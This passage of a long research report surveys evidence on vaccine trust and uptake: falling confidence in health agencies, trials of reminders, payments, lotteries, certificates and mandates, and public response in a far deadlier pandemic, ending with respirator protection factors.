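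Surveys by the Vaccine Confidence Project found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in 2018, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82 to 21 per cent. The questions were about vaccines in general, so the loss of trust went far beyond Dengvaxia. A large measles outbreak followed in 2019, but measles vaccination coverage had been too low to prevent outbreaks even before the scare. The surveys have no comparison group, unlike the Pakistani study, so they can't show how much of the outbreak was due to lost trust.

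### Trust in health institutions in 2026

American trust in federal health agencies has fallen quickly. CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance* reports a survey of 2,205 adults in March and April 2026, in which 50 per cent felt they could rely on CDC's health recommendations, down from 77 per cent a year earlier. Trust in the FDA was similar, at 53 per cent. Trust in state health departments fell from 80 to 66 per cent, and in local ones from 82 to 70 per cent.

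The fall followed major changes in federal vaccine policy. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 CDC announced that it would reduce the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. The American Academy of Pediatrics has issued its own schedule, and the American Medical Association has joined the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota in reviewing the evidence on flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines. Parents may therefore hear different advice from CDC and their child's doctor.

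Trust fell most among Democrats, who had trusted CDC most, and also fell sharply among Independents, while Republicans became slightly more trusting.

| Group | Could rely on CDC, 2025 | Could rely on CDC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

In the same poll, 91 per cent of Democrats still supported requiring childhood vaccines for school, compared with 65 per cent of Republicans. The most common concern about the agencies, at 68 per cent, was that their leaders follow personal beliefs. A fall in trust in the CDC therefore does not have to cause an equal fall in vaccination, because people can turn to their doctors, medical societies or state officials. In a new pandemic, however, these sources would have to agree on their advice and reach people quickly, and they do not control the federal vaccine supply.

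Trust in science has also fallen worldwide, but more slowly. CIDRAP's *Trust in science 'under pressure,' global survey finds* reports on the latest Wellcome Global Monitor, which surveyed more than 140,000 adults in 140 countries. In the 108 countries that took part in all three surveys, the share of adults with "some" or "a lot" of trust in science was 77 per cent in 2018, 80 per cent in 2020 and 72 per cent in the latest survey. In the same countries, the share with little or no trust rose from 13 to 19 per cent.

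Americans' loss of confidence in the CDC is not part of a general turn against science. The United States is among the countries with the highest trust in science, and the share of Americans who think science benefits most people in their country rose from 48 per cent in 2018 to 57 per cent in 2025.

Elsewhere, people's experience of institutions seems to strongly affect their trust in science. Among people with confidence in their country's health services, 43 per cent trusted science a lot, compared with 26 per cent of all respondents. Since 2018, strong trust has fallen by 8 percentage points among people who struggle on their income, but has held at about 40 per cent among those who live comfortably. If distrust comes partly from poor services and hardship, explaining the science better may do little to reduce it.

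### Trustworthiness and openness

Larson quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin, who argued that trust has no value without trustworthiness, and that the best way to create trust is "to establish and support trustworthiness". Larson says that people decide whether to trust an institution by judging whether it is competent and whether it means well. The CIA's vaccination drive and the Tuskegee study failed on intentions, while Dengvaxia was more a failure of competence.

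On this view, a health agency should aim to deserve trust, not simply to raise its poll ratings. Someone who distrusts an agency because it ignores evidence has judged correctly, and persuading that person to trust it could do harm. But being trustworthy is not always enough. Parents in Pakistan turned away polio workers who had nothing to do with the CIA's scheme.

Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks is one way for health authorities to be trustworthy, but it may reduce uptake. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine or a specific description of its good or bad features. Specific descriptions of bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine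 but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it reduced trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than disclosing a drawback does. Larson describes an experiment in which the psychologist John Kerr and colleagues gave people COVID-19 statistics with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. The statement hardly changed how trustworthy people found the source. Larson still argues that admitting uncertainty can build trust, and points to Newham in east London, where residents said that being told what was not yet known about COVID-19 vaccines had helped them trust the council's advice. Those running Newham's programme also listened to residents' concerns and changed its policies in response, so openness may not be the only reason for this trust.

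These experiments measured reactions to a single message, so they can't show whether the extra trust would last long enough to make up for the vaccinations lost at first. That probably depends on how likely the bad news is to come out anyway. A health authority that stays silent about a rare side effect may raise uptake for a few months, but if millions of people receive the vaccine, someone will almost certainly notice the side effect.

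## What has been shown to raise vaccine uptake

Health services can raise vaccine uptake within weeks, while rebuilding trust can take years. Randomised trials have shown that reminders and payments raise uptake, though most of the gains are modest. Vaccine certificates seem to have had larger effects, but this evidence comes from comparing countries and is easier to dispute. The evidence is weakest for attempts to change what people believe about vaccines, partly because most of those studies measure whether people intend to get vaccinated rather than whether they do.

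### Why intentions mislead

Researchers often show people a message and ask whether they would get vaccinated, because this is quick and cheap. In *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how well such answers predict behaviour. In early 2022 they randomly offered 5,324 Swedish adults different rewards, or none, for getting a COVID-19 booster within 30 days. They asked participants about their intentions, then tracked their vaccination records for 22 months.

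Intentions predicted who would get vaccinated but were a poor guide to which rewards would work. Among people offered no reward, those who intended to have the booster were 42 percentage points more likely to have it by the end of the study than those who did not. A guaranteed payment of about $20 raised intentions by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, but raised uptake within 30 days by 13 points. Offering a $20 donation to charity lowered intentions by 4 points but raised uptake by almost 5. The rewards seem to have worked mainly by getting people to act on intentions they already had.

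Messages can also raise intentions without raising uptake. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested a two-minute video correcting common misconceptions. The video slightly increased people's intentions to get vaccinated in online experiments, but had no detectable effect on uptake among patients. The online participants had to watch it, whereas fewer than 21 per cent of the patients chose to.

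### Reminders and reserved doses

In early 2021, Dai and colleagues ran their main trial among 93,354 patients of UCLA Health, a hospital and clinic system in Los Angeles. The patients' average age was 73, and all had received an invitation to be vaccinated but had not yet booked. Four fifths received a text message with a booking link, and the rest received nothing. Over the next four weeks, 13.9 per cent of the group without a reminder had a first dose at UCLA, and the reminder raised that share by 3.6 percentage points. The gap lasted for the eight weeks of follow-up.

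Some of these patients would otherwise have gone to another clinic. Counting doses given anywhere, the reminder raised uptake by 2.1 percentage points from 31.9 per cent. Telling patients that a dose had "just been made available to you" and inviting them to claim it added about one point to the effect of a plain reminder. A second trial, a week later, covered 67,092 people who had still not booked, and about six in seven of them received another text. After two weeks, that text had raised uptake by 1 point, again counting doses given anywhere, but by four weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant.

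Researchers have tested many message wordings at once in very large trials called megastudies. *A guide to megastudies* describes one from autumn 2020, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers to receive one of 22 messages about flu vaccination or no message. Every message raised uptake over three months. Another flu megastudy, described in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, compared 19 messages sent to patients who already had a doctor's appointment.

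The largest trial covered 3.66 million customers of CVS, another American pharmacy chain, in autumn 2022. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) found that text reminders raised uptake of a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, from about 5 per cent. This is a small effect, one extra booster for every 95 people, but text messages cost almost nothing. After 90 days the gain was still between 0.8 and 1 point, depending on the message. The reminders also raised flu vaccination by 0.3 points.

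Reserving a dose or an appointment can get people vaccinated sooner without changing how many eventually do. Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, studied 2,000 employees of an American health system that had set a deadline for COVID-19 vaccination. Texts with a reserved date raised compliance by 4.9 percentage points after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by week four, near the deadline. Vaccinating people two weeks sooner could still save lives in a fast-growing epidemic.

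Reminders seem to help most early in a rollout. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) tested them in Sweden. About 72 per cent of the comparison group got vaccinated within 30 days, and reminders made no clear difference. By then, few people can have been unvaccinated only because they had forgotten.

### Payments and lotteries

In a Swedish trial from May to July 2021, some of the 8,286 participants, aged 18 to 49, were offered about $24 to get a first dose within 30 days. The payment raised uptake by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 to 75.8 per cent, and uptake was still higher three months later. Three other approaches, including a quiz about vaccine safety and asking participants to list people who would benefit from their vaccination, did not significantly raise uptake, although some raised intentions to get vaccinated.

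Payments had a larger effect in the 2022 booster trial, perhaps because people were under less pressure to get a booster and only a third of the comparison group got one within 30 days. The longer follow-up also shows how much of the effect lasted.

| Reward for a booster | Gain after 30 days (from 32.3%) | Gain after 22 months (from 54.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed $20 | 13.0 points | 8.6 points |
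| Choice of the three rewards | 10.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 1% chance of $2,000 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |
| $20 donation to charity | 4.7 points | 0.6 points |

About a third of the initial effect of the guaranteed payment came from people who would have had the booster later anyway. Most people who claimed the money would have been vaccinated within 30 days without it, which raises the cost of each extra vaccination. About 45 per cent of those offered $20 earned it, so the average cost was $9 per person offered. Dividing that by the lasting gain of 8.6 percentage points gives about $105 for each additional person vaccinated. The same calculation for the 2021 trial gives about $430, because three quarters of the people offered $24 earned it and the gain was smaller. The payments are a transfer from taxpayers to other citizens, so the money is not lost to society.

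Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed 5,019 people from the 2021 trial and found no sign that payments made vaccines seem dangerous or discouraged people from getting vaccinated for free later. Critics had worried about both effects. People offered money were no less likely than the others to have a second or third dose without payment. They trusted vaccine providers as much and were no more likely to say they had felt forced. About a third did not answer the survey on attitudes, but the second-dose result comes from national records and covers everyone.

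American lotteries were less successful. In 2021 Ohio offered five weekly prizes of $1 million to vaccinated residents, and other states followed. *Association Between Statewide COVID-19 Lottery Announcements and Vaccinations* (Dave, Friedson and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 lottery states with the rest and found no increase in vaccinations. The estimated effect was 0.06 fewer first doses a day per 1,000 people, with a range from 0.43 fewer to 0.30 more. Even at the top of that range, a month of extra doses would have raised coverage by only 0.9 percentage points.

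Fuller, Kazemian and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries*, compared each of 18 lottery states with a weighted mix of states without lotteries and found a more favourable result. First doses rose in most of the lottery states, but the share of people completing the course was flat or lower in more than half. The researchers blame the lotteries' design, which rewarded only the first dose.

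Philadelphia's lottery entered every adult automatically, but winners could collect the prize only if they had been vaccinated before the draw. The organisers also gave residents of randomly chosen postal districts 50 to 100 times the usual chance of winning. In *What we learned from Philadelphia's vaccine lottery*, Milkman, Gandhi and Duckworth (2022) report that the better odds did not raise vaccination. Their best guess is that the lottery as a whole produced one extra vaccination for every $16 in prizes, but vaccinations rose similarly in Pittsburgh, which had no lottery. The Swedish lottery may have done better because its 1 per cent chance of winning was far higher than in a state-wide draw, or because its participants had all accepted two doses already.

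### Bringing the vaccine closer

In the CVS megastudy, 50,000 people received a vaccination reminder with an offer of a free return ride to the pharmacy. Behavioural scientists and members of the public expected this to work best, but it raised uptake no more than an ordinary reminder did. All participants had previously completed a course of COVID-19 vaccination, so most could evidently reach a clinic. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether free rides would help people who have never been able to reach one.

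Where clinics are far away or unreliable, access can matter much more. In rural Rajasthan, India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned villages to receive a reliable monthly vaccination camp. About 18 per cent of young children in those villages became fully immunised, compared with 6 per cent in villages without a camp. Adding a small gift of lentils for each visit raised the share to 39 per cent. In a trial in Sierra Leone, Niccolò Meriggi and colleagues (2024) sent COVID-19 vaccines and staff to remote villages, and uptake rose by about 26 percentage points within three days.

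Raising demand also doesn't increase uptake if no appointments are available. In *Effect of Targeted Behavioral Science Messages on COVID-19 Vaccination Registration*, an email to hesitant American health workers more than doubled registrations for a COVID-19 vaccine over three days. Many who registered then found no appointments available.

### Certificates and mandates

In the summer of 2021, several European governments began to require COVID certificates for entry to places such as restaurants and bars. A certificate showed that the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered from the virus or had recently tested negative. Unlike a strict mandate, the requirement let people legally remain unvaccinated, though regular testing was a nuisance.

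Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated the effect by modelling how vaccination would have continued without certificates. They treated the vaccine like a new technology, which some people adopt on their own initiative and others adopt because people around them have. In the simplest version of such a model:

new vaccinations per day = (p + q × F) × (M − F)

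Covid certificates raised vaccination coverage in France by an estimated 13 percentage points by the end of 2021. Coverage was 53.8 per cent when the government announced the certificates in July and 78.2 per cent at the end of the year, while a model predicted that it would have reached 65.2 per cent without them. The model predicts uptake from the share of people already vaccinated, the highest share the vaccine would ever reach, and how much people act on their own initiative or imitate others.

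The model's estimates are reliable only if nothing else changed the trend, but the Delta variant was spreading at the time and may have frightened people into getting vaccinated. Oliu-Barton and colleagues also compared each country with a weighted average of countries without certificates. The two methods gave matching results until the end of September, after which too few countries without certificates remained for comparison. Two other teams used different methods and studied different periods.

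| Country | Oliu-Barton and colleagues, to end of 2021 | Mills and Rüttenauer, to 40 days after introduction | Karaivanov and colleagues, to end of October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13.0 points | 12.8 points | 8 points |
| Italy | 9.7 points | 6.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Germany | 6.2 points | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 4.7 points |

All three studies find a smaller effect in Germany than in France. Germany already had higher coverage, and its rules varied by region and with the local infection rate. In Canada, another modelling study estimated that mandates raised uptake by 4.4 percentage points in British Columbia and 8.2 in Alberta, according to *Public attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccine mandates and vaccine certificates in Canada*.

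The University of Oxford, where Mills works, reports that uptake rose most among people under 30, and among those under 20 when the rules covered only nightclubs and large events. Among people over 60, the estimated gain was 8.9 percentage points in France and 4.4 in Italy. These smaller gains among older people limited the number of lives saved. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that certificates prevented about 4,000 deaths in France by the end of 2021. The extra people vaccinated made up 13% of the French population, or almost 9 million people, so that is roughly one death prevented for every 2,200 of them. The figure leaves out deaths prevented after 2021 and any reduction in spread.

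Vaccine mandates raised uptake less when people could easily avoid them. Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates* describes a study of nine American cities that required vaccination for indoor venues. The study found no consistent rise in first doses or fall in cases or deaths. Coverage was already high, many of the remaining people were firmly opposed, and customers could go to a neighbouring town. Mandates were more effective where people would otherwise lose their jobs. *COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate and Vaccination Rates in the US Military* found that uptake rose among active troops and that gaps by race and rank narrowed. Tulane University's *COVID-19 vaccination mandates boosted uptake among health care workers* reports that state mandates also raised uptake.

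Even a national vaccine mandate did not always produce a surge in vaccinations. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compared eight countries and found that daily doses continued to fall in Austria after it made vaccination compulsory, though they might have fallen faster without the law.

### Resentment and the case for compulsion

Mandates might raise uptake of one vaccine but lower uptake of later ones. An analysis of American states found that those with COVID-19 vaccine mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned mandates. Fitzgerald (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*. States with mandates differ from states with bans in politics and much else, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether mandates cause resentment.

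In interviews for *Identifying barriers and facilitators to COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, 19 of the 50 vaccinated Canadians who use drugs said that mandates had forced them to get vaccinated. This group is too small and unusual to show how common the feeling was, and the interviews don't show whether those who felt forced refused later doses.

The case for compulsion is that someone who declines a vaccine may harm others, by infecting people the vaccine cannot protect or by taking up a hospital bed that another patient needs. Certificates may also have spared vaccinated people from another lockdown. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimate that without them, France would have had 45 per cent more COVID-19 patients in intensive care at the end of 2021, bringing the total slightly above the number when it announced its third lockdown.

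Opponents reply that people have a right to decide what goes into their bodies, and that losing a job is too harsh a penalty for hesitating. The Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* states that New York City fired 1,430 workers who did not comply with its mandate, and that more than 90 per cent of restaurants reported problems with customers. The argument from harm is also much weaker for a vaccine that prevents deaths but hardly slows the spread, as with COVID-19 vaccines after Omicron appeared. On the evidence above, compulsion is easiest to justify when a vaccine blocks infection, the disease is severe and voluntary measures have fallen short.

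### Talking with a clinician

A health worker's recommendation is the most potent way to raise uptake, according to a 2021 review by the psychologist Noel Brewer, quoted in CIDRAP's *How physicians are rethinking vaccine conversations in an age of doubt*. Unlike a text message, a doctor or nurse can respond to a person's particular worry. Lori Handy, a doctor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, advises colleagues to ask parents for their biggest concern instead of assuming they know it.

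In motivational interviewing, the clinician asks open questions, listens, offers information only with permission and lets the person work out their own reasons for vaccinating. In Quebec, Arnaud Gagneur and colleagues (2018) offered such a conversation to parents in a maternity ward. At seven months, vaccination coverage was about 7 percentage points higher among these parents' babies than among babies whose parents had no such conversation. The researchers did not assign parents at random, so some of the difference may have had other causes. These conversations also take staff time, which would be scarce in a pandemic.

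### Misinformation and attempts to correct it

False claims can make people less willing to get vaccinated, at least for a while. In 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues randomly assigned 8,000 people in Britain and the United States to see either false claims about COVID-19 vaccines from social media or accurate information. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false claims lowered that intention by about 6 percentage points in both countries. The experiment measured intentions immediately after exposure, and people scrolling at home may pay less attention to what they see.

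However, false posts do little damage if few people see them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments on how persuasive different posts were with data on how many Americans saw them on Facebook in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but were viewed only 8.7 million times. Sceptical stories that nobody had flagged, many of them accurate reports from mainstream newspapers, reached far more people. One report about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination was viewed nearly 55 million times. Allen and colleagues estimate that unflagged content lowered Americans' intentions to get vaccinated by 2.3 points per Facebook user, about 46 times as much as flagged content did, so removing false posts would leave most of this effect in place. The 2.3-point estimate assumes that the effects of many views add up, but the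 difference in reach is not in doubt.

Correcting false claims about vaccines has done little to raise uptake in studies that measured it. The UCLA video and the Swedish quiz had no detectable effect. In the CVS megastudy, a reminder with a link to facts about boosters and a pharmacist's phone number raised uptake by 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the basic reminder. These were brief messages to broad groups, so the results do not rule out an effect on people who believe a particular falsehood and want an answer.

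Warning people about vaccine conspiracy theories in advance may work better than correcting them afterwards. Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas (2017) asked people whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child. Arguments against the conspiracy theories increased people's intention to vaccinate if they read the arguments before the theories, but not if they read them after. This is weak evidence about real vaccinations.

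AI chatbots can talk with millions of people at once, which clinicians can't. In 2025 Neil Sehgal and colleagues randomly assigned 930 parents who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine to a three-minute chat with an AI model, official health material or no message. The chat raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with no message, but did no better than the official material. After 15 days the chat's effect had faded, while the official material's effect persisted. Newer models may be more persuasive, but a trial would have to follow vaccination records to show that they increase uptake.

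### How far the remedies could go together

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when uptake started at different levels, so the last column of the table shows what share of the people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated got a dose because of the measure.

| Measure | Uptake without it | Gain | Share of the otherwise unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster reminder, CVS, 30 days | 5% | 1.05 points | 1% |
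| First reminder, UCLA, four weeks | 31.9% | 2.1 points | 3% |
| $24 for a first dose, Sweden, 30 days | 71.6% | 4.2 points | 15% |
| $20 for a booster, Sweden, 22 months | 54.1% | 8.6 points | 19% |
| Certificates, Germany | 67.3% | 6.2 points | 19% |
| Certificates, Italy | 70.4% | 9.7 points | 33% |
| Certificates, France | 65.2% | 13.0 points | 37% |

Suppose that 70 per cent of a population accepts a vaccine without any of these measures. If a reminder, a payment and a certificate reached 3, 15 and 37 per cent of the people still unvaccinated, and each worked as well after the others as it did alone, then:

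share still unvaccinated = 30% × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.63 = 15.6%

With all three measures, coverage would rise to about 84 per cent, or to 80 per cent with Germany's 19 per cent instead of France's 37. But the measures probably overlap, because someone who responds to $24 might also have responded to a certificate. If everyone who would respond to the other two measures would also respond to the certificate, coverage would be only 76 to 81 per cent. Stopping an outbreak from growing takes 83 per cent coverage for a disease with an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that blocks 80 per cent of infections, so even all three measures together might not be enough.

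The calculation may also be too optimistic about firm refusers, because many of the trials hardly included them. Everyone in the CVS and Swedish booster trials had already accepted COVID-19 vaccines. At UCLA, the reminder's effect was 2.3 points larger among people who had recently had a flu vaccine than among others. The Swedish booster payment worked, perhaps slightly less well, for people with doubts about safety, but they had already chosen to have two doses.

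Payments have generally worked well, but Campos-Mercade and colleagues note that the exceptions come from highly hesitant groups. The review *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* also found that payments moved undecided people more than people who had refused. In April 2021, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch asked 782 unvaccinated Germans how they would respond to different sums, and willingness to get vaccinated rose significantly only at €3,250 or more (*Payments and freedoms*, 2022). Real payments might do better, since the Swedish booster trial found that people's stated intentions understated the effect of money. But payments and reminders mostly help people do something they are already willing to consider, and a payment of $20 gives people who believe a vaccine is dangerous little reason to take it.

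## Vaccination and trust in a far deadlier pandemic

No pandemic since 1918 has killed even 1 per cent of humanity, so there is no direct evidence of how people today would respond to one that killed a tenth or more. Researchers can only infer the response from milder pandemics, small outbreaks of deadlier diseases and simple models. If half of humanity caught the disease, killing a tenth of humanity would take a fatality rate of one in five, dozens of times that of COVID-19.

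The most hopeful inference is that vaccine refusal would become rare as the danger grew. For that to happen, people would have to recognise the danger and accept a new vaccine because of it.

### Whether danger would reduce refusal

In 2007 Noel Brewer and colleagues combined 34 studies of about 16,000 people and found that those who felt more at risk from a disease were more likely to get vaccinated. Vaccination was only weakly correlated with how likely people thought they were to fall ill (0.26) and how severe they thought the illness would be (0.16). Beliefs about severity accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in vaccination. But most of the studies were about influenza, which few people regard as a mortal threat. The link with severity might be much stronger if some people expected a bad cold and others a one in five chance of death.

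Danger has a clearer effect on everyday caution. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used phone data to track visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but comparisons between neighbouring areas with different rules suggested that legal restrictions caused only 7 points of the fall. People began staying away before the restrictions started, and stayed away more in counties that had reported more deaths.

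Local illness seems to have persuaded some people to accept COVID-19 vaccines too. In September 2021, KFF asked Americans who had been vaccinated since June for their major reasons. Thirty-nine per cent cited the rise in cases from the Delta variant, and 36 per cent cited knowing someone who had become seriously ill or died. But 35 per cent cited rules that barred unvaccinated people from some activities, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

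People would find it harder to doubt the danger of a far deadlier disease. COVID-19 killed a little under 0.3 per cent of humanity, so someone with 150 acquaintances would on average have lost fewer than one of them. If a tenth of humanity died, the same person would on average lose 15. Fewer people would therefore probably refuse a vaccine out of complacency. It is less clear that fewer would refuse out of distrust, because someone who thinks the vaccine is causing the deaths will fear it more as deaths rise.

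Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-authored two of the risk estimates described earlier, has led biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy. He told 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 killed many people but was perhaps not deadly enough to make the public do whatever it took to stop it. He contrasted COVID-19 with SARS, a related and deadlier virus that countries contained in 2003. But SARS is weak evidence that fear helps contain a virus, because its patients mostly became infectious after they fell ill, which made it easier to contain than COVID-19.

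### Smallpox in 1947, influenza in 1976 and 2009

American vaccination campaigns against smallpox and influenza roughly test whether people accept vaccines more readily when a disease is more dangerous. In March 1947 a man who had travelled from Mexico died of smallpox in New York, and the city began offering free vaccination. Natural Selections' *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City* says that a second death, on 13 April, made the front page of *The New York Times* and drew larger crowds to the clinics.

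The usual figure for New York City's 1947 smallpox campaign is 6.35 million vaccinations in 29 days, in a city of nearly 8 million. Virology Blog gives 5 to 6 million, and the lowest estimates are around 2.5 million. The doses that Natural Selections lists add up to only about 3 million, though the city may have obtained more later. In *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited*, Sepkowitz also suspects an unusual method of counting, and describes pushing, deceit and shortages in a campaign remembered as heroic.

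In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a new influenza virus that resembled the one from 1918, and the government set out to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. In 2009 a new influenza virus did cause a pandemic, but most cases were mild and most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

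| Campaign | Visible threat | Share vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, New York, 1947 | 12 cases and two deaths | A third to four fifths in a month |
| Influenza, United States, 1976 | One death and no pandemic | About a fifth in ten weeks |
| Influenza, United States, 2009 | Widespread but mostly mild illness | About 27% over the season |

The pattern fits the idea that people accept vaccines more readily against a deadlier disease. But New Yorkers in 1947 had seen only two deaths in the outbreak. They already knew smallpox was deadly, and its vaccine was more than a century old. People would have no such familiarity with a new pathogen or its vaccine. City & State (2021) also credits the 1947 response to strong public health systems and good communication.

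Severity can't explain why vaccine uptake differs between countries facing the same virus. In 2009 about 60 per cent of Swedes accepted the influenza vaccine, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of people in France. Mass vaccination may also not have been necessary in the 1947 campaign. By 15 April health workers had isolated or vaccinated every known contact of the first patient, and this may have ended the outbreak.

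### When fear turns against the authorities

Ebola is the best evidence that a high death rate does not guarantee cooperation. The disease killed about two thirds of known patients in the 2018–2020 epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Patrick Vinck and colleagues (2019) surveyed 961 adults in the affected cities of Beni and Butembo soon after the epidemic began. A quarter did not believe the outbreak was real, and fewer than a third trusted the local authorities. People with less trust were less willing to accept a vaccine or seek treatment.

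In December 2018 the authorities gave people another reason for suspicion when they excluded Beni and Butembo from a presidential election, citing Ebola and insecurity. Protesters then attacked an Ebola centre in Beni. WHO counted nearly 400 attacks on health care in the DRC in 2019. Some came from armed groups with their own aims, but responders have also been attacked in countries without a civil war. In 2014 villagers in Womey, Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to explain the disease.

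Even so, WHO reported that more than 90 per cent of people offered the Ebola vaccine in the DRC accepted it, though that figure comes mostly from ring vaccination and so leaves out many people who hid from contact tracers. Most people close to a deadly disease may want protection, even while a hostile minority makes it dangerous to vaccinate them.

A deliberate release would probably create more suspicion than a natural outbreak, because people would wonder who was responsible and whether the same people had prepared the vaccine. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a small precedent. American officials advised about 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores to take antibiotics for 60 days, but only 44 per cent of those surveyed later said they had done so. Officials then offered an anthrax vaccine without saying whether they recommended it, and fewer than 200 people took it. Anthrax does not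 spread between people and most of the 10,000 were probably never exposed, so this only suggests how people might respond in a pandemic.

People may also do nothing because they think nothing will help. Schoch-Spana and colleagues advise experts to present catastrophic biological risks together with practical solutions, so that audiences don't become fatalistic.

Fear could also keep essential workers at home. A government planning document quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* projects that up to 40 per cent of workers could be absent in an extreme pandemic. In 2005, nearly half of 308 public health employees in Maryland told Ran Balicer and colleagues that they would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic. Such predictions are unreliable, and most health workers kept working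 during COVID-19, but their risk of death was far lower than one in five. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, warns that absence on this scale could be catastrophic for vital industries. There might then be too few workers to make and deliver vaccines, even if people were desperate for them.

Even if fear of the disease eventually persuaded doubters to get vaccinated, they might decide too late. Suppose infections double every five days, patients die 20 days after infection and one in five infected people dies. When one person in 1,000 has died, those deaths come from the 0.5 per cent of the population who were infected 20 days earlier. Infections have since doubled four times, to 8 per cent. By the time someone had waited another ten days for reassurance about the vaccine, about a third of the population would have been infected. With a deadlier disease, deaths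 at least give an earlier warning. If only one infected person in 100 died, the wave would be almost over before deaths reached one in 1,000.

### Vaccines that are late or do not work

The argument so far assumes that a vaccine exists for people to accept. Snyder-Beattie doubts that one would be ready in time. He says the Omicron wave infected about 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks, and even the 100-day target is slow by comparison. An attacker might also choose a pathogen because existing vaccines do not protect against it. Some natural pathogens are also hard to vaccinate against, and researchers have spent four decades trying to make an HIV vaccine.

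Approving a vaccine quickly also reduces trust. To save time, regulators might authorise a vaccine after a trial of 3,000 people, which would probably miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000. Accepting that uncertainty would be reasonable if people had a 10 per cent chance of dying from the disease, since even a vaccine that killed one recipient in 1,000 would be a hundred times safer than the disease. But people who doubted the vaccine would be right that nobody had ruled out rare harms.

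Snyder-Beattie still expects medicine to end a severe pandemic eventually. The other three pillars of his plan, *The Four Pillars*, are protective equipment, clean indoor spaces and early detection, which are meant to keep people alive and society running until then. They block, destroy or detect pathogens in general, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first, and they require no injection. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, from rebuilding.tech, criticises American emergency planners for spending most of their budget on drugs and vaccines that each target a single pathogen.

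### Respirators

The plan's main equipment is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means 1 per cent of the particles get through. *The Four Pillars* compares four kinds of mask.

| Type | Typical protection factor | Price |
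|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

If both people in a conversation wear respirators that filter incoming and outgoing air by a factor of 100, exposure falls 10,000-fold. The plan estimates that measles in a typical workplace causes at most about one infection every four minutes. A 10,000-fold reduction would stretch that to one every four weeks, which is longer than a measles patient stays infectious.

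That calculation assumes a perfect seal and constant use. Someone who takes the respirator off for 5 per cent of the time in equally contaminated air inhales about 6 per cent of the particles (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05), which lowers the protection factor from 100 to 17. Snyder-Beattie says the model he favours fits 90 per cent of faces at the first attempt, but that testers still need to find out how well respirators fit after eight or ten hours. Beards break the seal, and some people can't wear a respirator for religious or medical reasons.

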